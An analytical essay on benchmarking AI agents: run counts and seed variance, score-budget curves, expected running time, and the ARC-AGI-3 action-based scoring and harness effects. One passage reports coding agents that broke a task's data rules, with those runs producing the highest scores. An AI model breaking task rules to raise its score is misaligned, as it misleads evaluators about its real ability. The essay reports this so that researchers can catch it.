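The least reliable input to such a calculation is σ, which is usually estimated from earlier runs. With three normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could be anything from half the estimate to six times as large. With ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Because n is proportional to σ², a true σ of 1.8 times the estimate more than triples the number of runs needed. Ten pilot runs per agent are therefore a better basis for planning than three. Researchers should also fix the final number of runs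 before they look at the comparison, since stopping as soon as the new agent is ahead favours lucky results.

Testing whether an agent can ever pass an obstacle requires a different calculation. A researcher needs 15 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the example agent find the 100 points at least once, because the chance that all 15 runs miss them is 0.818¹⁵, or just under 0.05.

### The case for few runs

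Cost is a good reason to stop at three runs. Kim and Hwang ran five language-model agents on ten games with three seeds. At their prices, these 150 runs cost $600 to $900, and ten seeds would have cost $2,000 to $3,000. Reinforcement learning can be far more expensive. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol.

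The easiest way to reduce this uncertainty is to pool results across games. If scores on each of ten games varied as much as in the example, three runs per game would give the overall average a standard error of 26.7 ÷ √30 = 4.9 points, compared with 15.4 for one game. The researcher would have a more precise estimate of the average over these games, but not of the score on any single game.

When Kim and Hwang replaced GLoW's method of comparing several attempts from the same position with simpler reflection on the latest attempt, the score on Zork1 fell from 73.0 to 70.0 and the score on Deephome from 75.0 to 56.7. Neither drop is convincing alone, because the reduced version's scores had reported standard deviations of 13.6 and 21.7. But scores fell on five of the six games and stayed the same on the sixth. If the change made no difference, all five would move in the same direction only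 6% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the researchers had used the same six games to choose a setting for the full version.

Recent measurements of language-model agents, mostly in programming, also show that scores pooled across tasks vary much less than scores on single tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the same coding agent had scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, though half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while the overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top two agents kept their places in all three rounds.

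Three runs of each agent can establish a difference of a little over two points when the standard deviation is 0.94, but the difference would have to be about 60 points when the standard deviation is 26.7, as in the example. Three seeds may therefore be plenty for a benchmark with many tasks but far too few for Enchanter.

Scores vary between runs even on a large benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A ten-point improvement might be visible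 in a single run. The researchers accept that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups but argue that decisions based on noise do more harm in the long run.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical. Small rounding differences in the computation can change one word, and every later word depends on it. In one example, two runs shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. They did not test games, but a text adventure with hundreds of commands gives the differences plenty of time to grow.

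*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) is the closest parallel to a single game because it tests coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Each of six combinations of agent and model ran 52 times. Identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, while the averages of the best and worst combinations were only 0.0095 apart. In comparisons with three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The 40 runs estimated for Enchanter are at the low end of this range.

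Their study also gives a reason to inspect unusually high scores. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. With three runs, one such run could decide a comparison. A researcher who sees scores of 45, 50 and 90 should read the log of the third run before averaging and publish all three scores.

A few runs can still be enough for someone who only wants a good result. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded runs that broke the rules and kept the best of three attempts, the program they kept was reliably better than one from a single attempt. They picked the best program using one set of flights and measured it on another. A player who wants one good route through Zork1 can likewise run GLoW three times and keep the best route, without knowing whether GLoW is better than IGE.

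## Comparing at equal budgets and at equal scores

Repeating the runs makes each agent's score more certain, but GLoW still has 1,000 steps and XTX has 800,000. To make such a comparison fair, a researcher can give both agents the same interaction budget and compare their scores. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a target score and compare steps to target, the number of environment steps each agent uses before it first reaches that score.

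The better design depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who can run only 5,000 steps in a slow game needs the scores at that point, while one who needs an agent to get past a particular obstacle wants to know how many steps that takes.

### One curve for both comparisons

A score–budget curve plots the score against the number of steps used so far, and it contains both comparisons. Take an invented language-model agent and an invented reinforcement-learning agent that each play for a million steps:

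| Steps used | Language-model agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 30 |
| 200,000 | 45 | 40 |
| 300,000 | 45 | 45 |
| 700,000 | 45 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 70 |

A vertical line through the plot at 1,000 steps gives the comparison at an equal budget, 40 points against 0. A horizontal line at 40 points gives the comparison at an equal score, 1,000 steps against 200,000. The ratio between the two step counts depends on the target:

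| Target score | Language-model agent | Reinforcement-learning agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| 45 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 30 |
| 60 | never | 700,000 | undefined |

Researchers who stopped the first agent at 1,000 steps and the second at a million could report that the first needs "1,000 times fewer steps", but none of the four targets gives that ratio. Researchers should fix the targets before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the 40 and leave out the 45. Known obstacles in the game and round fractions of the maximum score make good targets.

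The step axis should be logarithmic, so that every factor of ten takes up the same width. On a linear axis that runs to a million, the first 1,000 steps would fill a thousandth of the plot, and the language-model agent's whole rise would be too narrow to see. On a logarithmic axis, the horizontal distance between two curves at the same score also corresponds to the ratio of their step counts.

To draw the curve, a researcher records the score at fixed points such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps and averages over runs at each point. Maximum and average scores need separate plots. If a run ends early, its best score so far can be used for the remaining points, as Cui and colleagues do.

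The two invented curves cross at 300,000 steps. The language-model agent is the better choice below that budget and the reinforcement-learning agent above it, so a report should give the crossing point and name no overall winner. Averaging each curve into one number doesn't identify a winner either, because the ranking depends on whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic. With straight lines between the listed points, the language-model agent averages 45.0 and the reinforcement-learning agent 50.1 on a linear axis up to a million steps. On a logarithmic axis from 100 steps to a million, they average 39.4 and 18.1, respectively.

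### Runs that never reach the target

Steps to target is harder to calculate when some runs fail. Suppose an agent reaches the target after 400 steps in one run and after 700 in another, while a third run stops at its limit of 1,000 steps without reaching it. Averaging the two successes gives 550 but ignores the failure. Counting the failure as 1,000 steps gives an average of 700, which is still too low, because that run would have needed more than 1,000.

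Researchers in black-box optimization have the same problem. Their programs search for the lowest value of a function that they can only evaluate one point at a time, and some searches get stuck. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2021), in *COCO*, which describes their software for comparing such programs, use a measure that is usually called expected running time:

expected running time = steps used in all runs ÷ number of runs that reached the target

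A successful run counts only until it reaches the target, so the example gives (400 + 700 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 1,050 steps. This estimates the average number of steps a user would need if they stopped each unsuccessful run after 1,000 steps and restarted with a new seed until one succeeded. With a success rate of two thirds, each success comes with half a failed run on average. Successful runs take 550 steps on average, so the expected total is 0.5 × 1,000 + 550 = 1,050 steps.

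The estimate depends on when the researcher stops an unsuccessful run. If the third run had continued to 5,000 steps and still failed, the estimate would be 6,100 ÷ 2 = 3,050. With a limit of 700 steps, it would be 1,800 ÷ 2 = 900. The researcher therefore has to report the limit with the estimate. If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero, and the researcher can only report something like "not reached in three runs of 1,000 steps".

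Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of how often an agent fails. If two of the three succeed, the 95% interval for the success probability is 9% to 99%. With the same running times, the expected running time could then be anywhere from about 560 to 10,200 steps. An agent that succeeds in two of three runs may well be as reliable as one that succeeds in all three.

### Testing "100 to 800 times fewer interactions"

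Kim and Hwang write that GLoW performs comparably to the best reinforcement-learning methods with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. Both ratios compare total budgets, which are 1,000 steps for GLoW, 100,000 for RC-DQN and 800,000 for XTX.

Comparing agents at equal performance requires knowing how many steps each took to reach the same score. On Zork1, GLoW's average maximum is 73.0. XTX finished with an average maximum of 152.7, so it must have passed 73.0 before the end of its 800,000 steps. GLoW may also have reached its best score well before step 1,000. The two budgets are therefore only upper limits on the steps each agent needed, and their ratio is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true ratio. The true ratio would be 80 if XTX took 80,000 steps to pass 73 points and GLoW took 1,000, but 1,200 if XTX took 600,000 and GLoW took 500.

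The published range may be too low for RC-DQN, even if it is too high for the other agent. In the rerun by Tuyls and colleagues, RC-DQN's maximum score on Zork1 was 53.0. If that run was 100,000 steps long, RC-DQN had not reached 73 points by the end of its budget, so it needs more than 100 times as many steps as GLoW to reach that score, or more than 60 times as many if replayed actions count.

We can't report a ratio at a target of 100 points because XTX reaches it, but GLoW's runs stopped at 1,000 steps with lower scores. Nobody knows whether longer runs would have reached it. Extending each GLoW run to 5,000 steps would cost $20 to $30 at Kim and Hwang's prices. For XTX, saved training logs would be enough, since they contain the step at which its best score first passed each target.

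### Why cutting a long run short can be unfair

The long-budget agent's score at step 1,000 of an existing run can be a poor basis for an equal-budget comparison, because researchers choose an agent's settings for the budget they plan to use. Many reinforcement-learning agents start by acting at random and do so less often as the run continues. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning*, lower RC-DQN's share of random actions from 100% to 5%. If that decline were spread evenly over all 100,000 steps, the agent would still choose 99% of its commands at random at step 1,000, so its score at that point would mostly reflect the schedule for random actions.

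A well-known Atari comparison shows how much the settings matter. The SimPLe agent learns to predict the game's next screens from 100,000 steps of play, then practises mostly on its own predictions. Rainbow, which learns directly from play, looked very inefficient by comparison at that budget. But Rainbow's usual settings are meant for 200 million frames, or 50 million steps. With those settings, Rainbow plays 20,000 steps before it starts to learn and then updates its network once every four steps, so it makes only about 20,000 updates in its first 100,000 steps.

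Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?*, retuned Rainbow for the short budget. The retuned agent, DER, starts learning after 1,600 steps and updates at every step, so it makes about 98,000 updates from the same amount of play. It outperformed SimPLe overall. Agarwal and colleagues later used DER to re-examine other published improvements.

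An agent's curve with one set of settings is only a lower limit on what the method can do at a shorter budget. A fair comparison at 1,000 steps would retune both agents for that budget, with the same number of trial runs for each. The reinforcement-learning agent might still score close to zero, but the researcher would then know that the low score comes from the method rather than its settings.

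Extending the runs of short-budget agents can disadvantage them in the same way. Kim and Hwang chose three explorations per selected position for GLoW by comparing scores at 1,000 steps. They attribute the weaker results with five explorations to the small number of positions the agent can then select, which can be as low as three. By their formula, 5,000 steps would guarantee ⌊5,000 / (50 × 5)⌋ − 1 = 19 selections with five explorations. Five might then work better than three, in which case a curve drawn with three would understate GLoW's performance.

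Atari 100k has since become a separate field, in which researchers design agents for 100,000 steps from the start. EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), averaged nearly twice the human score. In 2025, Burchi and Timofte reported a mean of 162% of the human score in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, with an agent that does not search during play. These results are weak evidence of which agent would be best after 50 million steps.

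Ye and colleagues also wrote that EfficientZero came close to the score of DQN, an early deep-learning agent, with 500 times less data. This is again the ratio of total budgets, 200 million frames divided by 400,000. DQN may have come close to its final score long before its last frame. If so, the ratio at an equal score would be smaller.

### RC-DQN with a tenth of the steps

Guo and colleagues compared agents with different budgets on Jericho as early as 2020. Their RC-DQN treats the game's text as a passage and a command pattern such as "break … with …" as a question about it, and fills the blanks with objects from the passage. A second version, MPRC-DQN, also looks up earlier messages that mention the same objects. Both agents took 100,000 steps. Guo and colleagues list 1 million steps for DRRN and Template-DQN and 1.6 million for KG-A2C. The DRRN figure should be 1.6 million. Kim and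 Hwang's table has the same error, which they may have copied from Guo and colleagues.

At least one of the two new agents matched or beat the best of the three older ones on 25 of 33 games, including five on which no agent got beyond its starting score. MPRC-DQN scored higher than DRRN on 18 games, tied on 13 and scored lower on 2.

Matching or beating another agent's score with fewer steps is stronger evidence than a high score from a larger budget. Any extra points cannot come from extra play, so no correction for the budget is needed to show that the agent did better. How many steps it saved remains uncertain. Guo and colleagues plot learning curves for their agents and draw the best older result as a horizontal line. On most games, their curves pass the line very early in training, so the new agents needed far fewer than 100,000 steps to match it. The line does not show when the older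 agent reached that score.

Suppose RC-DQN passes DRRN's final score after 20,000 steps. If DRRN first reached that score at the end of its 1.6 million steps, RC-DQN needed 80 times fewer steps. If DRRN reached it after 160,000 steps and then stopped improving, RC-DQN needed 8 times fewer. The ratio of the agents' total budgets, which is 16, does not measure how many fewer steps RC-DQN needed to reach the same score.

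It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from the new way of reading. RC-DQN and DRRN both updated their networks 100,000 times, but between updates DRRN collected steps from 16 games at once, while RC-DQN took a single step. DRRN might have done nearly as well with one game and a sixteenth of the steps, but the published comparison doesn't include that run. Guo and colleagues also changed which past steps the agent learns from, favouring episodes that scored above the recent average. An older agent with the same change might have needed fewer steps too.

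RC-DQN no longer leads DRRN on Zork1. In 2020 it averaged 38.8 points to DRRN's 32.6, but DRRN averaged 40.3 when Tuyls and colleagues reran it for 800,000 steps. RC-DQN came within two points of that score with an eighth as many steps.

### Planning iterations on Zork1

A budget can also be a number of planning rounds. Shi and colleagues compare MC-DML on Zork1 with MC-LAVE and with PUCT-RL, a similar agent that does not share value estimates between commands with similar meanings. Both rivals alternate between 25 sessions of tree search and a round of learning:

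| Iteration | Planning sessions so far | PUCT-RL after learning | MC-LAVE after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 75 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

MC-DML scores 48.66 with tree search alone. Shi and colleagues compare this result with the first iteration of the other two agents. That iteration contains 25 planning sessions, while MC-DML's result seems to come from one session per run, so the budgets were probably unequal, although the comparison suggests they were the same. The difference favors the other two agents, but MC-DML still leads by 12 points.

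One session of MC-DML is a closer match for the tree search that PUCT-RL and MC-LAVE run in their first iteration, before any learning. At that stage, PUCT-RL scored 31.9 and MC-LAVE scored 30.4, so MC-DML leads by about 17 or 18 points at a roughly equal budget.

Comparing at an equal score gives only a lower limit on how many more sessions or simulator calls the rivals need. Neither rival reached MC-DML's Zork1 score of 48.66 in 100 sessions, so each needs more than 100 times as many sessions as MC-DML. The limit is less certain in simulator calls. By the earlier estimates, one session of MC-DML takes at most about 1.6 million calls, and 100 sessions of MC-LAVE take 39.9 million. MC-LAVE therefore needs more than 25 times as many calls to reach the same score, assuming that its sessions have the usual depth of 10.

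Shi and colleagues say that PUCT-RL and MC-LAVE had both stopped improving after four iterations. PUCT-RL did lose 0.8 points in the fourth iteration, but MC-LAVE gained 2.2, and two more gains of that size would have taken it past MC-DML. Running a fifth and sixth iteration would show whether MC-LAVE can reach MC-DML's score with 50 more sessions.

Iteration count is a poor budget for comparisons across games, since a session on Ztuu takes more than six times as many simulator calls as one on Pentari. Plotting score against simulator calls would put all three agents on one axis, but none of the published tables include the call counts needed.

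### TALES at 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 steps

The newest version of *TALES* has the best published data on how language-model agents use extra steps. Cui and colleagues ran their models at four step limits and report how many points a walkthrough earns by each one. The averages below for 300 and 1,000 steps are calculated from their figures for individual games.

| Step limit | Walkthrough, average of 54 games | Walkthrough, Zork1 | Agents tested |
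|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 29.1% | 76 model configurations, five seeds each |
| 300 | 86.4% | 77.4% | seven models, one seed each |
| 500 | 95.8% | 100% | two models, five seeds each |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 100% | three models, Zork1 only, number of seeds not stated |

Cui and colleagues chose 100 steps as the main limit because this leaves enough time to explore the easier games in the suite and shows which models deserve a longer run on Jericho. They found that most of the unfinished Jericho runs had already stalled near the limit, so more steps would have helped few of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had 40 points in Zork1 by step 71 and spent the last 30 steps walking through familiar rooms and repeating failed ideas. Among five strong models without a separate reasoning phase, only 19.5% of the Jericho runs gained any points in the last 25 steps, compared with 33.6% among five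 models with such a phase.

They tested this by giving seven models 300 steps instead of 100. This raised Jericho scores by up to 16.4%, but some models gained very little. The best predictor of the gain was whether a model still reached new situations late in its first 100 steps, measured on simpler games outside Jericho. Ranking the models by this measure closely matched ranking them by gain, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Models that kept repeating failed commands gained least. The exact correlation is unreliable because the test used only seven models and one seed and considered several candidate predictors, but the pattern agrees with the 100-step runs.

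Running only one seed is less of a problem here than on a single game, because each score is an average over 54 games. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of that average across seeds was only 1.2 to 1.8 points at 100 steps. A gain of 16 points is much larger than that, but a two-point difference between two models' gains could be luck.

The strongest models no longer stop improving near 100 steps. In the 500-step runs, GPT-6 Astra rose from 24.9% at step 100 to 66.9% at step 500, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 20.0% to 57.0%. Both scores for each model can be taken from the same runs because the prompt does not mention the step limit. A model that knew it had only 100 steps might collect easy points first and score higher than it would at step 100 of a longer run.

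At an equal budget of 500 steps, Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 9.9 points. Astra reached Opus 5.5's final score of 57.0% in roughly 300 to 400 steps, a saving of between a fifth and two fifths. This range is estimated from the walkthrough's scores. According to Cui and colleagues, the walkthrough's lead over Astra stays between 29 and 33 points from step 100 to step 500. The walkthrough averages 86.4% at step 300 and 94.3% at step 400, so Astra must have had about 53% to 57% at step 300 and 61% to 65% at step 400.

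The walkthrough also helps to separate the effect of a short budget from that of weak play. Astra earned 43% of the walkthrough's score at 100 steps and 70% at 500, so the relative gap narrowed. In 29 of the 54 games, none of its five runs reached the full score within 500 steps, although the walkthrough reaches it in 21 of those games. Cui and colleagues conclude that the step limit does not explain the missing points. That is true for a player who knows the solution, but an agent that has to explore needs more steps than a walkthrough. Astra's average was still rising between steps 400 and 500, so a longer run would probably have earned at least a few more points.

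In older 1,000-step runs on Zork1, OpenAI's o3 had 13.3% of the points after 100 steps and 20.9% after 1,000, still below the 29.1% that the walkthrough earns in its first 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with reasoning and 16.9% without. The version without reasoning typed "quit" repeatedly after step 479, so it played for less than half its budget.

o3's 20.9% on Zork1 is about 73 of 350 points, the same as GLoW's average maximum with 1,000 steps. The budgets match, apart from GLoW's replayed actions, but the agents differ in almost everything else. GLoW used a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, but had Jericho's valid-action list and could return to archived positions. The o3 agent had a simple prompt and no valid-action list. The equal scores suggest that GLoW's method can make up for a weaker model on this game. A more direct test would be to run o3 with GLoW's method and GPT-4.1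 mini with the simple prompt.

With the same simple prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 earned all 350 points within 500 steps in each of its five runs. If the target is 102 points, the walkthrough's score at step 100, Opus 5.5 reached it in every run, while o3 had not reached it after 1,000 steps. Putting an upper limit on the ratio of o3's steps to Opus 5.5's would require running o3 for longer.

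## Scores that include the number of actions

A score–budget curve shows the score and the step count separately. A benchmark can also combine them, so that an agent scores less if it uses more steps. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does this with 135 small puzzle games. The foundation made 25 public and keeps the rest private for tests and contests. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and is not told the rules or the goal. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels (six to ten in the public games), and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

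### From actions to a score

ARC Prize counts an action each time the agent submits an input that affects the game state. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent's own software don't count. An action is almost the same as an environment step, except that the definition seems to leave out inputs with no effect. However, in an account of an earlier contest, the foundation calls an agent's fruitless clicks "moves". Anyone who wants to reproduce a score should check how the software counts such inputs.

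In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report, the foundation calculates the score in four steps:

1. Baseline. About ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle person's count, h. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the two in the middle.
2. Level score. If the agent completes the level in a actions, it scores (h / a)², up to a cap of 1.15. An agent that uses twice the human count scores 25%, and one that uses ten times the human count scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0.
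3. Game score. This is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.
4. Total score. This is the average over all games.

An invented game with five levels shows how the steps combine:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
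| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 36.7%. If the agent had matched the baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10 ÷ 15 = 66.7%. No agent that misses level 5 can score more than that, however few actions it uses.

The cap lets an agent make up for one slow level, but the foundation's documents give two values for it. The report's text and the online documentation limit the level score to 115%. The report's equation applies the limit before squaring, which allows 1.15² = 132%. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game. It can then use about 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100% for the game if the cap is 115%, or 68% more if the cap is 132%.

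### The 2025 preview contest

The foundation tried out the idea in a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025, using three public games for development and three private ones for judging. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | guided random search, neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
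| Fluxonian | language model with a special-purpose language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Blind Squirrel | guided random search, rules | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Play Zero Agent | random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | guided random search, map of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | guided random search, rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |

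Explore It Till You Solve It ranks third by levels completed but sixth by score, just behind an agent that completed a single level. Fluxonian is tied for fifth by levels completed but ranks second by score. Explore It Till You Solve It completed 2.4 times as many levels as Fluxonian but took 23 times as many actions. Second prize went to Blind Squirrel rather than Fluxonian, so the score alone did not decide the prizes.

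The total number of actions doesn't predict the score well. GuidedRandomAgent took less than a sixth as many actions as StochasticGoose and came last. The method compares actions level by level and only for completed levels, so an agent that takes 100,000 actions on a level without completing it scores zero for that level, the same as an agent that stops after ten. StochasticGoose averaged 14,220 actions per completed level. Taking that many actions on a level that a person completes in 60 would score almost nothing, so StochasticGoose must have completed some levels far more quickly and taken most of its actions on others.

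It is unclear whether the contest already used the squared ratio. ARC Prize describes the agent's actions as a percentage of the human's and mentions neither squaring nor level weights. Tomas Engine's entry scored 3.70%, or 1/27, which is what a full score on one of nine equally weighted levels would add to an average over three games. With the present weights, level 1 of a five-level game could add at most 1/15 × 1/3 = 2.2%, so the contest probably used equal weights. A full score is 1 with or without squaring, so this entry doesn't show whether the contest squared the ratio.

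The contest shows that counting actions changes the ranking, but not how much more the ranking would change if efficiency were squared. Squaring can reverse the order of two agents. If one agent completes ten levels at 10% efficiency and another completes one level at 60%, their level scores add up to 1.0 and 0.6 without squaring, but to 0.10 and 0.36 with it.

Guided random search won both prizes, and the foundation concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by brute force. For the full benchmark, it tested each game with random players for up to a million steps and required that they complete no level after the first. This requirement reduces the advantage of a large interaction budget before any scoring formula is applied.

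### Objections to the human baseline

At release, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the cap on a level score was 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April 2026, the foundation replaced these rules with the median and the cap of 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons:

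- Luck: on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the lowest action count. The second-best player was often someone who had chosen luckily, so a sensible player could lose much of the score to one bad guess.
- Single slow levels: a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

The choice of baseline can greatly change an agent's score. In an invented example, ten people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 34, 38, 42, 50, 60, 75 and 90 actions. An agent that takes 42 actions scores (24 / 42)² = 33% under the old rule, which uses the second-best count as the baseline, and 100% under the new rule, which uses the upper median of 42.

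The foundation put the overall effect at about half a percentage point, which is large relative to the best models' scores, since these were below 1% at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the launch coverage and 0.50% in the April report. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules can't lower the score of an unchanged run, so the April table presumably contains new runs.

The median also has a weakness. It includes only the people who completed the level, and they can be too few to measure human performance. In the public game sp80, two of twelve players finished all six levels, so the baseline for level 6 is the action count of the slower of the two. That level carries 6/21, or 29%, of the game's weight. An agent that takes 120 actions scores 100% on the level if the slower player also took 120, but 25% if that player took 60.

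A score of 100% is also much better than typical human play. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Many testers never finished, and someone who matches the baseline on the first four of six levels and then stops scores 10/21, or 47.6%. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one.

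The testers also had little reason to save actions, because they earned $5 for each game they solved regardless of how many actions they took. The models don't know the scoring rule either, so the conditions are similar, but the baseline shows how many actions people take when they want to finish rather than the fewest they could manage.

### Objections to squaring

The foundation squares the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%. It argues that such a score would not separate near-human play from much weaker play. Squaring spreads out the scores of agents close to human efficiency but compresses the differences between slow ones. Agents that need five and ten times as many actions as a person score 4% and 1%, although the first learns twice as fast.

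Applying the formula to the Jericho agents would hide most of the differences between them. If two agents reached the same point after 1,000 and 1.6 million steps, their scores would differ by a factor of 1,600², or 2.56 million. The slower agent's score would round to zero, and so would the scores of agents that took a tenth as many steps.

Squaring can also put an agent that completes only part of a game ahead of one that completes all of it. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game, using twice as many actions as the human count on each, while another matches the human count on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth. The first agent scores 25% and the second scores 40%. Without squaring, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 40%.

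Uneven play also raises the score. An agent with 60% efficiency on every level scores 36%. An agent with 100% efficiency on levels that carry half the weight and 20% on the rest has the same average efficiency but scores (1 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 52%.

To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent on its official leaderboard once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The report *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for a strong agent because a level completed with six times the human number would earn only 2.8%. But an agent that needed ten times the human number on every level would score 1% without the limit and 0 with it, and 1% was more than any frontier model scored at launch. The limit also makes it impossible to see how many more actions a stopped agent would have needed, which is the same problem as with runs that never reach the target.

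### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

At release, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in the foundation's report. Readers can infer very little about what a model did from a score this low. If the 55 games in the test set had six levels each, a model would score about 0.5% by completing level 1 in six games at human efficiency, or in 52 games with three times as many actions as a human.

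The models then improved quickly, but part of the improvement came from the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and the game and controls what stays in the model's memory. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and old messages were summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

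The foundation now tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following scores and total costs (here to the nearest $100) on the semi-private games, for six settings of how much the model reasons:

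| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, starts with the 99.9% score and doesn't mention the harness in its opening. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts that score with the 62.7%, which comes from a different reasoning setting. When the setting is the same, the adapter adds 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort. The 99.9% is the highest of six adapter scores that lie within 3.2 points of each other, so some of its lead over the other five may be luck.

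Both harnesses count actions the same way, so counting doesn't explain the gap. In the Standard harness, the model has to work out again what it inferred from earlier moves, unless it wrote a note. Two agents with equal interaction budgets therefore may not be able to use the same amount of experience.

The score does not include cost, although the foundation plots the two together. Averaged over 55 games, the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the 99.9% run $342. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In the adapter, runs with more reasoning per action cost less in total at every setting, probably because the model needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls.

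The foundation says in its report that it made an "opinionated decision" to let the number of actions stand for data, time, computation and risk. Fewer actions mean less data and less exposure to danger in the game, but not necessarily less computation, since a model can reason for hours between two actions or write its own copy of the game and search for a solution there. Astra took the second approach in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat and one to predict patrols. The scoring rule doesn't count steps in such a copy because they never reach the real game.

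The 2026 ARC Prize contest limited computation directly by requiring entrants to run their agents on fixed hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor in nine hours. The winner scored 72.56% in the final results, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). When a contest limits hardware and time and also penalizes extra actions, an entrant can't raise its score by using more computation.

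### What happens above the human baseline

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at max effort in the Provider Adapter (a different run scored 99.9%). In the 98.6% run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average, the ratio h / a is about 2.07 and its square is about 4.3, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. An agent that exactly matched the baseline on every level would use about twice as many actions as Astra but score higher, at 100%.

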